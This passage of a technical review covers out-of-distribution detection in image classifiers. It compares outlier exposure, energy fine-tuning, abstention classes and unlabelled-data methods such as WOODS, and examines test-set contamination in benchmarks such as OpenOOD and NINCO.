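The developer chooses λ, the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when every known class gets a probability of 1/K. For a classifier of cats, dogs and horses, an outlier with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% adds about 2.03 before weighting. Equal probabilities add 1.10, the minimum for three classes. At test time, the system thresholds MSP, as it would with an ordinary network.

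### Energy fine-tuning

Because softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, training can change that level without disturbing the class probabilities. Weitang Liu and colleagues used this freedom in 2020. Their score, the free energy, summarises the level in one number:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Familiar images should have low energy and unfamiliar ones high energy. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same three probabilities as logits of −8, −9 and −10, but the first set has an energy of −2.41 and the second has an energy of 7.59.

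A developer can compute this score for any finished classifier. Energy fine-tuning goes further and trains the classifier on outliers to widen the gap in energy:

L = cross-entropy on ID images + λ · { mean over ID images of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + mean over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))² }

The margins m_in and m_out are target energies, with m_in the lower. If they are −8 and −2, an ID image or an outlier with an energy of −5 adds a penalty of 3² = 9. An ID image at −9 adds nothing, because it is below m_in.

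### What the methods have in common

An optimally trained classifier with an abstention class (class K+1) gives that class a probability equal to the share of outliers among training images like the input. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that outlier exposure (OE) and energy fine-tuning depend on the same share, though they use it differently.

For OE, take all the training images that look like x, counting each according to its weight in the loss. A fraction p(i | x) of them are ID images, and these belong to class k with probability p(k | x, i). The rest are outliers, whose target is 1/K for every class. If the network outputs q(k | x), its average loss on these images is proportional to:

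−Σₖ [ p(i | x) · p(k | x, i) + (1 − p(i | x)) / K ] · log q(k | x)

The terms in square brackets sum to one over the K classes, so this is the cross-entropy between a fixed distribution and the network's output. Cross-entropy is smallest when the two are equal, which gives:

q(k | x) = p(i | x) · p(k | x, i) + (1 − p(i | x)) / K

OE's confidence score is the largest of these K values. It therefore depends on both how familiar the image looks and how clear its class is, and a high level of one can make up for a low level of the other.

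Suppose there are ten classes. One image looks familiar but could belong to either of two classes, with p(i | x) = 0.9 and a top class probability of 0.5. Another looks more like an outlier but resembles only one known class, with p(i | x) = 0.4 and a top class probability of 1.0. Both images get an OE score of 0.46, the first from 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1/10 and the second from 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6/10.

| Score at the optimum | Familiar but ambiguous image | Outlier-like but clear image |
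|---|---|---|
| Abstention class, 1 − p(K+1 \| x) | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Abstention class, highest known-class probability | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| OE, highest probability | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A system with an abstention class can easily separate the two images by thresholding the K+1 output. No threshold on OE's confidence can separate them, because that confidence is only the highest class probability, which is the same for both images. The full lists of OE probabilities do differ, since the eight classes ruled out for the ambiguous image get 1% each, while the nine ruled out for the clear one get 6% each.

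Sometimes the output of a network trained with Outlier Exposure (OE) doesn't contain the information needed to tell outliers from in-distribution images. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies the issuing country of a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design and the other is the same for every country, and half of the training photographs show the common side. The best output for those photographs is an equal probability for every country. If the training outliers are poker chips, OE trains the network to give them the same equal probabilities, so its output can't separate the chips from half of the coins. A threshold that accepts 95% of the coins would also accept every chip. A classifier with an abstention class could easily separate them, because a chip looks different from both sides of a coin.

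Under the OE formula, λ can also change how images are ranked. In the ten-class example, doubling λ halves the odds that each image is ID, and the scores become 0.43 for the ambiguous image and 0.33 for the clear one. Halving λ instead gives 0.48 and 0.61, which reverses the order. Reweighting the outliers can therefore change OE's AUROC and FPR95 even in the ideal case, but it never changes the ranking by the K+1 output.

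Energy fine-tuning has a simpler optimum. For images like x, the average energy penalty is p(i | x) · (E − m_in)² + (1 − p(i | x)) · (m_out − E)² when E lies between the margins. Setting its derivative to zero gives:

E(x) = p(i | x) · m_in + (1 − p(i | x)) · m_out

The best energy is an average of the two margins, weighted by how familiar the image looks. With margins of −8 and −2, the best energy is −7.4 for the ambiguous image and −4.4 for the clear one. Energy ranks images in the same order as the K+1 output would, and the class probabilities are the same as an ordinary ideal classifier's.

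A developer can also estimate p(i | x) directly by training a discriminator that only tells ID images from outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues combined such a discriminator with a classifier in a single network, where the two share every layer except the last. K of the network's outputs form an ordinary softmax, and one more gives the probability that the image is ID. Unlike OE or an abstention class, the discriminator can learn from unlabelled ID images. In a test with labels for only 10% of the ID images, the combined network worked better than OE.

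### Does the abstention class beat outlier exposure?

Thulasidasan and colleagues reported that the abstention class performed much better than OE with a Wide ResNet. FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected, as in their other tables. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs.

| OOD test set | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, abstention class | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, abstention class |
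|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.8% | 2.0% ± 0.7 | 42.9% | 40.5% ± 12.0 |
| LSUN scenes | 12.1% | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 57.5% | 9.3% ± 4.6 |
| Places365 scenes | 17.3% | 0.2% ± 0.1 | 49.8% | 23.4% ± 5.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.7% | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 12.1% | 13.3% ± 14.7 |

The abstention class does far better than OE on scenes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, neither method is clearly better on house numbers or noise. OE has the higher AUROC on both, but by less than one standard deviation. On text classification, the abstention class did better in most comparisons but much worse in some. In one of these, its FPR95 was 70.9%, against 33.0% for OE.

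Thulasidasan and colleagues took OE's image results from the paper that introduced it, so the gap may partly reflect differences in training. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed most of those differences by training Wide ResNets with the same schedule and changing only the objective. Their five settings were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with two different outlier collections, and nine broad animal classes from ImageNet with the remaining ImageNet classes as outliers. The average FPR95, here the share of OOD images accepted, was 60.8% for a plain classifier, 19.5% for OE and 19.3% for the abstention class. The network with a discriminator reached 18.4% when its score combined class confidence and familiarity. The differences among the outlier-trained networks are small, and each average covers only one network per setting.

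For CIFAR-100 with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, Bitterwolf and colleagues used the OE network that Hendrycks's group had released. Its AUROC on LSUN was 95.6%, against 95.5% for the abstention class. Thulasidasan and colleagues had reported 83.4% for OE and 97.7% for the abstention class. The test sets differ, since Bitterwolf and colleagues used only 300 classroom images from LSUN, but they did not find the same large advantage on scenes. The abstention class's lead over OE in the 2021 paper therefore seems at least partly due to how that comparison was set up.

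The averages combine test sets with substantially different results. They include two kinds of artificial noise, which the outlier-trained networks almost always rejected. On photographs, the choice of score mattered more than the choice between OE and an abstention class. The next table gives the share of OOD images accepted by networks trained on outliers from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs.

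| ID set | OOD test set | Plain classifier | OE | Abstention class, K+1 output | Abstention class, highest known class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 72.0% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.5% | 47.4% | 11.6% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 84.6% | 93.9% | 84.5% |

The last two columns come from the same networks. Thresholding the K+1 output rejects house numbers much better than OE does but accepts more near-OOD images than even a plain classifier does. Thresholding the highest known-class probability instead brings the results close to OE's. This agrees with the analysis, in which that probability and OE's score have similar formulas.

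Energy fine-tuning fits the theory less well. It accepted 65.6% of CIFAR-100 images with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, and 92.8% with the roles reversed. These rates are closer to those of the K+1 output than to those of OE. On house numbers, its rates were 10.4% and 39.5%, closer to those of OE. Fine-tuning lasted only 10 epochs, while the other networks trained for 100, so it may have stopped well short of its optimum.

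Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the highest known-class probability, with either an abstention class or a discriminator, as the safest choice when nobody knows which OOD images will appear. It depends less on the choice of outliers and, unlike OE, can handle the euro coins.

### Softer targets for outliers

OE trains the network to give every known class the same probability on an outlier, even when the image looks more like one class than another. A school bus, for example, looks more like a truck than a cat. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that this "over-softening" discards useful information. Their method, adaptive confidence outlier exposure, replaces the uniform target with a flattened version of the network's own output.

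To flatten the output, the method divides the logits by a temperature T above 1 before applying softmax. Suppose the school bus has logits of 3 for truck, 0 for cat and 0 for dog, which give probabilities of 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. With T = 2, the target becomes 69%, 15% and 15%, so truck is still the most likely class. The method learns T along with the network, keeping it between 1 and 10. In the CIFAR-100 runs, T settled between 1.5 and 2 before falling slightly. The method doesn't use T at test time.

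One gradient step of OE with learning rate η shrinks the gap between the truck and cat logits by η times the gap between their probabilities, or 0.86η. With the softened target, the gap between the target's own probabilities is subtracted from the gap between the network's probabilities, so the logit gap shrinks by only 0.33η. The target then changes with the network's next output. For any fixed T above 1, an output matches its own softened target only when its logits are equal, so the method still pulls outliers towards equal probabilities, but more weakly.

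Wan and colleagues also present a theoretical upper bound on how far the average confidence of ID images can exceed that of OOD images, and they conclude that uniform targets make this bound lower. A lower upper bound does not prove that the actual separation is smaller, so the evidence for the method is mainly its experimental results.

They tested it with ResNet-18 networks on OpenOOD v1.5. The outliers for the CIFAR experiments came from 597 Tiny ImageNet classes. For ImageNet-200, whose ID set is 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes, the outliers came from the other 800. The comparison included OCL, which puts outliers in an extra class. The table gives the share of OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted, first for near-OOD sets and then for far-OOD sets.

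| ID set | MSP, no outliers | OE | OCL (extra class) | AOE (joint training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% / 31.7% | 19.8% / 13.1% | 22.6% / 14.4% | 17.4% / 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.8% / 58.7% | 30.7% / 54.8% | 30.5% / 51.1% | 30.1% / 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 54.8% / 35.4% | 52.6% / 35.2% | 51.6% / 34.3% | 50.8% / 33.1% |

OE does better than the extra class on CIFAR-10 but slightly worse on the other two ID sets. On ImageNet-200, none of the three outlier methods gains more than about four points over plain MSP.

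AOE improves on OE in all six comparisons, mostly by one to three points. The exception is CIFAR-100 against far-OOD images, where it gains 8.7 points. With a Wide ResNet, that gain shrinks to 1.3 points, because OE already accepted only 36.3% of these images and AOE accepted 35.0%. The gains in Wan and colleagues' abstract also slightly overstate the improvement, because they come from whichever of the method's two versions did better on each test.

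Another experiment casts doubt on the explanation. Wan and colleagues gave outliers random soft labels, which contain no information about which known class an image resembles. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the share of far-OOD images accepted from 54.8% to 50.2%, about half of AOE's improvement. On CIFAR-10, the random labels did slightly worse than OE on far-OOD images, so resemblance may matter more there. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE's advantage shrinks when outliers resemble none of the known classes, because the softened targets are then nearly uniform.

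Mixture outlier exposure (MixOE) softens the targets by blending images. A blend of 70% ID image and 30% outlier gets a target that is 70% true label and 30% uniform distribution. MixOE did much worse than OE in Wan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, accepting 51.5% of near-OOD images. Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also blended the logits and added a penalty to keep the blended logits consistent with the logits of blended images. On bird species, with the original MixOE paper's blending setting, FPR95 fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, but accuracy also fell from 84.9% to 81.5%. They did not include ordinary OE, so the experiment doesn't test whether the blending improves on it.

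### A comparison on diseased apple leaves

Most of these experiments use CIFAR or ImageNet. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compares the methods on photographs of apple leaves from the Plant Pathology 2021 dataset. The classifier had to recognise healthy leaves and four diseases: scab, rust, powdery mildew and frog-eye leaf spot. Shah removed rare classes and leaves with several labels, which left 15,675 images, and used 8,527 of them for training and 3,135 for testing.

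Every method used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers label them confidently and wrongly. The OOD test sets were Stanford Cars, Flowers102 and a collection of textures, none of which appeared in training. Shah measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the five classes, which gives rare mildew the same weight as common scab.

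The comparison also included a classifier with sigmoid outputs and a method called WOODS. The sigmoid classifier computes 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ)) for each class separately, so the outputs needn't sum to one and all five can be low. WOODS learns from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images. It is trained to reject as much of the mixture as possible while keeping false alarms on known ID images and the classification loss below set limits.

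| Method | Balanced accuracy | Cars, AUROC / FPR95 | Textures, AUROC / FPR95 | Flowers, AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 93.4% | 48.2% / 100% | 77.5% / 94.2% | 41.5% / 100% |
| Sigmoid outputs | 94.2% | 75.1% / 90.4% | 84.4% / 66.0% | 79.4% / 74.5% |
| Abstention class | 94.4% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99.9% / 0.1% |
| OE | 93.6% | 87.3% / 55.1% | 93.3% / 27.6% | 82.6% / 84.7% |
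| Energy score, no fine-tuning | 93.4% | 51.6% / 99.5% | 77.7% / 95.6% | 40.4% / 99.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 93.8% / 30.6% | 94.2% / 23.1% | 95.2% / 21.2% |
| WOODS | 91.6% | 77.7% / 85.8% | 87.4% / 59.7% | 76.2% / 84.7% |

Shah does not specify which images count as positive for FPR95, so AUROC is the safer column to compare with other studies.

The abstention class was almost perfect on all three test sets. It also had the highest balanced accuracy, 94.4%, one point above the softmax baseline, but most of that gain can't be attributed to the extra class. Shah's abstention network used six sigmoid outputs, one of them for outliers, so the fair control is the network with five sigmoid outputs trained without outliers, which reached 94.2%. The 0.2-point difference is too small to show an improvement without repeated runs, and Shah gives only one figure per method.

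The evidence for a gain in detection is much stronger. Compared with the same sigmoid control, the abstention class raised AUROC on flowers from 79.4% to 99.9%. The control did surprisingly well, and on flowers it even had a lower FPR95 than OE, although OE had trained on outliers.

Shah treated the abstention class as an approximate upper bound and left it out of the ranking because it assumes access to labelled OOD data. But OE and energy fine-tuning trained on the same 1,600 images and also require a developer to know which images are outliers. The network with the abstention class started from the ImageNet weights, while the OE and energy networks started from the finished softmax baseline and used a lower learning rate. Part of the abstention class's lead may therefore come from training on the outliers for longer or with larger weight updates.

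Shah used the lower learning rate because OE did not converge stably when trained from scratch on roughly 10,000 images, although Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended training that way. A high learning rate with a large λ pushed the probabilities towards uniform on leaves as well as outliers. In energy fine-tuning, a high rate prevented a useful energy gap from forming. WOODS was even harder to tune. In early runs, the weight on one of its constraints grew past 20 and validation accuracy dropped by 20%, until Shah capped that weight at 5.

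Of the methods Shah ranked, energy fine-tuning detected outliers best, but its balanced accuracy was 1.1 points lower than the baseline's. Shah set its margins to the baseline's median energies on validation leaves and validation outliers. Without fine-tuning, the energy score performed almost the same as softmax confidence, and slightly worse on flowers. Shah also measured the distance from each flower image to its five nearest training leaves in the network's features. That distance alone had an AUROC of 81% with the baseline's features and 98% after energy fine-tuning, so the training had changed the features as well as the score.

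The baseline's result on flowers may contain an error. Shah's table gives an AUROC of 41.5%, which is worse than guessing, but the text gives 58%. Reversing the ranking of the images turns an AUROC of 41.5% into 58.5%, so one of the calculations probably ranked them backwards. If the higher value is right, the sigmoid outputs improved on softmax by about 21 points on flowers instead of 38.

Shah used one dataset, tried only a few settings for each method and reported the best. The test images of cars, textures and flowers all look different from close photographs of apple leaves, so the outliers may have taught the abstention class little more than to tell the two apart. Shah did not test leaves from other crops or apple diseases outside the five classes, which a grower would be more likely to photograph by mistake.

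## How far the gains extend beyond the outliers used in training

The abstention class worked almost perfectly in Shah's apple-leaf study, but in Bisgin and colleagues' ImageNet tests it helped far more with classes that supplied the training outliers than with unseen classes. Training on outliers strengthens the features that separate the known classes from those particular outliers, and other unfamiliar images may not have those features.

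### Keyboards, porcupines, cups and skyscrapers

Li and colleagues used a small example to test whether the gains extend beyond the outliers used in training. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with images of cups and skyscrapers in the abstention class, and tested it on the other 96 classes. The network was good at rejecting bottles and cans, which resemble the outliers, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

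A network could solve this training task with only two features, by labeling anything with fur a porcupine, anything with rows of keys a keyboard, and putting everything else in the abstention class. This network would label every training image correctly and reject a bottle, but it would classify a hamster as a porcupine. Training would not correct that mistake, because porcupines are the only furry things in the training set.

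Li and colleagues used the language model BERT to compare class names as a measure of how closely the classes resemble each other. Similar names don't always mean similar images. The mice in CIFAR-100 are animals, for instance, but BERT may also place "mouse" near "keyboard" because of the computer device.

The experiment shows how an abstention class can fail, but it doesn't measure how often larger systems fail this way. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the network saw at most 1,000 outliers from two classes, whereas Thulasidasan and colleagues used 100,000 varied web images. With a collection like that, fur alone would probably not separate porcupines from the outliers.

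Li and colleagues found related problems when they applied the Mahalanobis detector to classifiers trained on all of ImageNet-1K. Keeping only the main directions of variation in the features of ID images and one set of OOD images raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For one vision transformer, however, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A deployed system could not choose directions this way, because doing so requires the OOD test images, but the result shows that features that help detect one kind of unfamiliar image can hurt detection of another. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure (OE) on ImageNet photographs, detection improved on most OOD sets but not on MNIST's handwritten digits.

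The apple-leaf study had the opposite arrangement, with narrow known classes and broad outliers. A network that learned to tell apple leaves from everything else would therefore reject cars, flowers and textures without having seen any of them. In the other arrangement, known classes such as keyboards and porcupines have little in common, and outliers such as cups and skyscrapers represent very little of what else might appear.

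A score can depend less on the particular outliers used in training if it also measures how closely an image resembles the known classes. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a network together with two small sets of directions in its feature space, one fitted to ID images and the other to outliers. They reconstruct each test image's features from each set. The score is the outlier set's reconstruction error minus the ID set's, so it is high when the ID directions describe the image much better.

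For example, an ID image might have an outlier error of 0.8 and an ID error of 0.1, for a score of 0.7. An image unlike either training set might have 0.8 for both errors, for a score of 0. A threshold of 0.5 would reject it even though it doesn't resemble the outliers. A hamster with features close to a porcupine's would still pass the threshold. Shen and colleagues report better detection than recent methods on several benchmarks, but they describe their outliers as a proxy for the OOD images a system will meet.

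### The design of OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues designed OpenOOD v1.5 so that the training outliers and the OOD test images come from different classes. It has four standard benchmarks, each with its own in-distribution dataset.

| ID set | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Training outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, house numbers, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 |
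| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, house numbers, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None |

Zhang and colleagues made TIN-597 by taking the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removing 203 related to CIFAR classes. TIN-597 therefore shares no classes with Tiny ImageNet, despite its name. ImageNet-800 contains the ImageNet-1K classes that are not in ImageNet-200. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K.

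The benchmark prescribes no training outliers for ImageNet-1K because Zhang and colleagues found it hard to collect images that did not overlap with the test sets. They also knew of no method trained on outliers that had succeeded at that scale. The benchmark supplies separate OOD validation images for tuning. For CIFAR, these are 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that are not used in the test.

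### Outlier training against post-hoc scores

A post-hoc score uses an ordinary classifier without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues compared 20 such scores with methods trained on outliers, using ResNet-18 and averaging three training runs. The table gives AUROC for maximum softmax probability (MSP), for the best post-hoc score in each row, and for OE.

| ID set and OOD group | MSP | Best post-hoc score | OE |
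|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 90.6% (nearest neighbours) | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 93.5% (ViM) | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3% | 81.1% (highest logit) | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8% | 82.9% (relative Mahalanobis) | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3% | 83.7% (temperature scaling) | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1% | 93.9% (ASH) | 89.0% |

OE beats MSP by about four to eight points on the CIFAR benchmarks. On ImageNet-200, it beats MSP by only 1.5 points on near-OOD images and trails it by 1.1 on far-OOD images. Wan and colleagues also found little benefit from outlier training on ImageNet-200 in more recent tests.

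The post-hoc column somewhat overstates how well these scores would do in practice, because a different score is best in each row and a developer would have to choose one without knowing the test results. ASH, which removes many of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest, is the best on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-10, however, it reaches only 75.3% for near-OOD and 78.5% for far-OOD, well below MSP.

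Outlier data does not guarantee an improvement even on the CIFAR benchmarks. Maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD) trains several output layers to give different predictions on outliers. On CIFAR-100, its near-OOD AUROC was 77.1%, about three points below MSP's. UDG, which uses clustering to pick OOD images out of a mixed pool, scored eight to nine points below MSP on ImageNet-200. Because these methods also change other parts of training, their poor results don't show that the outliers themselves hurt performance.

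The benchmark has no outlier-trained methods for ImageNet-1K. On that dataset, with a ResNet-50, ASH reached a far-OOD AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 85.2% for MSP. The gain was much smaller on near-OOD images, from 76.0% to 78.2%. A method's gain on far-OOD images is therefore a poor guide to its gain on near-OOD images, with or without training outliers.

The ordinary classifiers in these comparisons use cross-entropy loss, which is probably not an unusually weak baseline. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared it with three other losses on OpenOOD's CIFAR and ImageNet-200 benchmarks, with five training runs each. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent near-OOD and far-OOD results overall. However, the study paired each loss with its own score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the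 effect of the loss.

### Overlap between training and test images

OE's largest gain over MSP was on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the TIN-597 outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. The other is CIFAR-10, where OE did slightly worse than a plain classifier in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests. If OE's AUROC against CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD were also close to MSP's overall AUROC of 80%, OE would need about 97% against Tiny ImageNet to average the reported 88.3%.

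TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet share no classes, but both consist of ImageNet photographs, whereas CIFAR images come from 80 Million Tiny Images. A network might therefore learn to recognise some visual trace of ImageNet photographs and reject Tiny ImageNet partly for that reason, even though the classes don't overlap. Zhang and colleagues excluded the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet used in earlier papers because obvious artefacts made them trivial to detect.

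In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers included classes that also appeared in the OOD test sets. Zhang and colleagues say this turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. High scores in that setup show only that a network can recognise outlier classes it has already seen.

Pre-training can create a similar overlap. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply among the best models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, although their ID accuracy was close to that of other strong models. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, so these models could have learned the supposedly unfamiliar classes during pre-training.

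*In or Out?*, by Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, tests for the same effect on another test set, NINCO, and finds no substantially different benefit for the classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K. The two results may be compatible, because most NINCO images come from other collections. A model could therefore have seen the classes in pre-training without having seen the images.

### Known objects in OOD test sets

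Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein counted an image as OOD for ImageNet-1K only if it contained no object from the 1,000 known classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets and excluded any they could not decide on. The table gives the share of the remaining images that contained an object from a known class.

| Test set | Images with a known object |
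|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap was in the labels. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has one called "hay". Other images happened to include a known object, such as a plate next to a table knife.

Suppose a share c of the test images contain known objects, so that accepting them wrongly counts as a false positive. If the detector accepts a share a of these and a share f of the truly unfamiliar images, the measured false positive rate is:

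measured rate = c · a + (1 − c) · f

For SSB-hard, c is 0.416. A detector that accepts 95% of the images with known objects would have a measured rate of 39.5% even if it rejected every unfamiliar image. If it accepted half of the unfamiliar images, the measured rate would be 68.7%. The true distortion is probably smaller, because detectors can easily miss objects in the background.

Contamination can also hide differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein removed the Species images that contained known objects, the false positive rate of a vision transformer fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis detector. A better classifier can look worse on a contaminated test set because it recognises more of the known objects. For example, the vision transformer accepted an image of a flying fox because it recognised oranges in the background. A weaker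 ResNet-50 wrongly predicted a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that it rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as correct.

The same problem weakens one of Li and colleagues' examples of overconfidence. They found that confidence scores were about as good as chance at separating ImageNet images from the "striped" images in Textures. Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein point out that these images often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. Some of the classifier's confidence may therefore have been justified.

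SSB-hard is also one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet test sets by how difficult they were for detectors, so contamination may partly explain why SSB-hard counts as near-OOD.

Some SSB-hard images show objects from ImageNet-1K classes, which is a further problem for ImageNet-200 because its training outliers come from the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes. If these objects were spread evenly over all 1,000 classes, about 33% of SSB-hard images would show an object from an outlier class and 8% an object from an ID class. The overlap with the outliers should favour methods trained on them, so OE's 1.5-point gain over MSP is less impressive.

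Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid contamination, checking each of its 5,879 images themselves and sorting them into 64 classes. Even on these images, their best detector on average, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis scoring, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, 84% of donuts and 73% of chicken quesadillas. The classifiers often classified these as sea lions, bagels and burritos.

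The fur seals could be distinguished. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, identified 92% of them correctly. This suggests that suitable training examples can help with a particular near-OOD class, but a developer would have to know that fur seals were likely to appear.

Some detectors also failed on images that should have been easy to reject. With a ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every plain black image, while MSP rejected them all. A deployed system could receive such images if its camera failed or something covered the lens.

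### Unfamiliar classes and unfamiliar appearances

A test set without known objects can still be misleading, because a detector may reject its images for differences in lighting, camera or drawing style instead of recognising that the objects are unfamiliar. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to isolate the effect of new classes by taking their test images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K.

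They removed classes above or below the known classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. "Frozen dessert", for example, could include the known class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because WordNet's categories for them are inconsistent. Finally, they removed classes that people could not reliably tell from known ones, as with violas and violins. The final set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

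To compare the effects of new classes and new appearances, Yang and colleagues divided ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R into 100 subsets each, based on each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image. ImageNet-R shows ImageNet classes in other styles, such as drawings. They measured distance using features from a network trained without labels on a different dataset. At similar distances, the newer detectors reacted more strongly to ImageNet-R than to ImageNet-OOD, meaning they were better at detecting a known object in an unusual style than an unknown object in a familiar one.

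The problem can arise even without a change in style. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's prediction stayed the same, but the image's rank fell by 38.4% under ViM and 39.6% under ReAct, two newer detectors. Across nine detectors and 13 network architectures, the newer methods were only slightly better than MSP at identifying ImageNet-OOD images.

ImageNet-OOD leaves out unfamiliar animals and plants, so it cannot be used to test how well a detector would handle a fur seal, for example. NINCO includes such organisms, since more than half of its classes come from the Species dataset, but changes in appearance may affect its results more than those on ImageNet-OOD.

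OpenOOD's full-spectrum benchmarks test whether detectors mistake new appearances for new classes. They add blurred, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ID test set, and a detector should accept these too. On ImageNet-1K, MSP's AUROC fell by about 15 points for near-OOD images, to 60.8%, and by about 13 points for far-OOD images, to 72.3%. These results come from detection without outlier training, but outlier training carries a similar risk. If the outliers differ in style from the ID images, the network may learn to reject that style.

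### Learning from unlabelled deployment images

A developer can train on images from the setting where the classifier will work instead of guessing which outliers will be useful. In 2022, Julian Katz-Samuels, Julia Nakhleh, Robert Nowak and Yixuan Li proposed WOODS, which does this with an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, so nobody has to identify the unfamiliar ones.

Let π be the share of OOD images in the mixture. The share of the mixture that the detector accepts is:

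A = (1 − π) · a_ID + π · a_OOD

Here a_ID and a_OOD are the shares of ID and OOD images the network accepts. WOODS minimizes A subject to a limit on the classification loss and a requirement that the network accept, for example, 95% of the labelled ID images. If the ID images in the mixture resemble the labelled ones, the network must accept about 95% of those too, so it can lower A only by rejecting more OOD images.

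With 10% OOD images in the mixture, A would be 95.5% if the detector accepted them all and 85.5% if it rejected them all. The network can learn from this difference even though no images are labeled as OOD. The number of accepted images changes in jumps, so WOODS replaces it with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can use. If the network breaks one of the limits, WOODS increases the penalty for breaking it.

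This requires enough unfamiliar images to affect A noticeably. If they made up 0.1% of the mixture, rejecting all of them would lower A by just 0.1 percentage points, which random variation could easily hide.

The familiar images in the mixture must also look like the labelled ones. Suppose all the labelled photographs came from an old camera and the deployment images came from a new one. A network could lower A by rejecting everything from the new camera. It would appear to meet the ID limit because it still accepted 95% of the labelled images, but it would reject most of the familiar images it saw in use.

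WOODS did worse than OE in Shah's apple-leaf study, but the study did not test WOODS under the conditions it was designed for, because the cars, flowers and textures in the test had not appeared in training. Training WOODS on unlabelled images from the same setting as the test images would be a fairer test of its main advantage.

Even training on unfamiliar images from deployment helps only if later ones resemble them. Li and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for self-driving cars, which can meet a different kind of unfamiliar object each time. A car that has learned to reject earlier objects could still mislabel a new one.

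## Learning to abstain without outlier images

To train on outliers, a developer has to guess what unfamiliar images will look like. Other methods train a network to abstain using only ID images. They come mostly from research on selective classification, which tries to lower the error rate on the images a classifier does not abstain on. Some of them add an output with the same form as an abstention class, but the network learns to use it from ID images instead of outliers.

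### Learning to pass on difficult images

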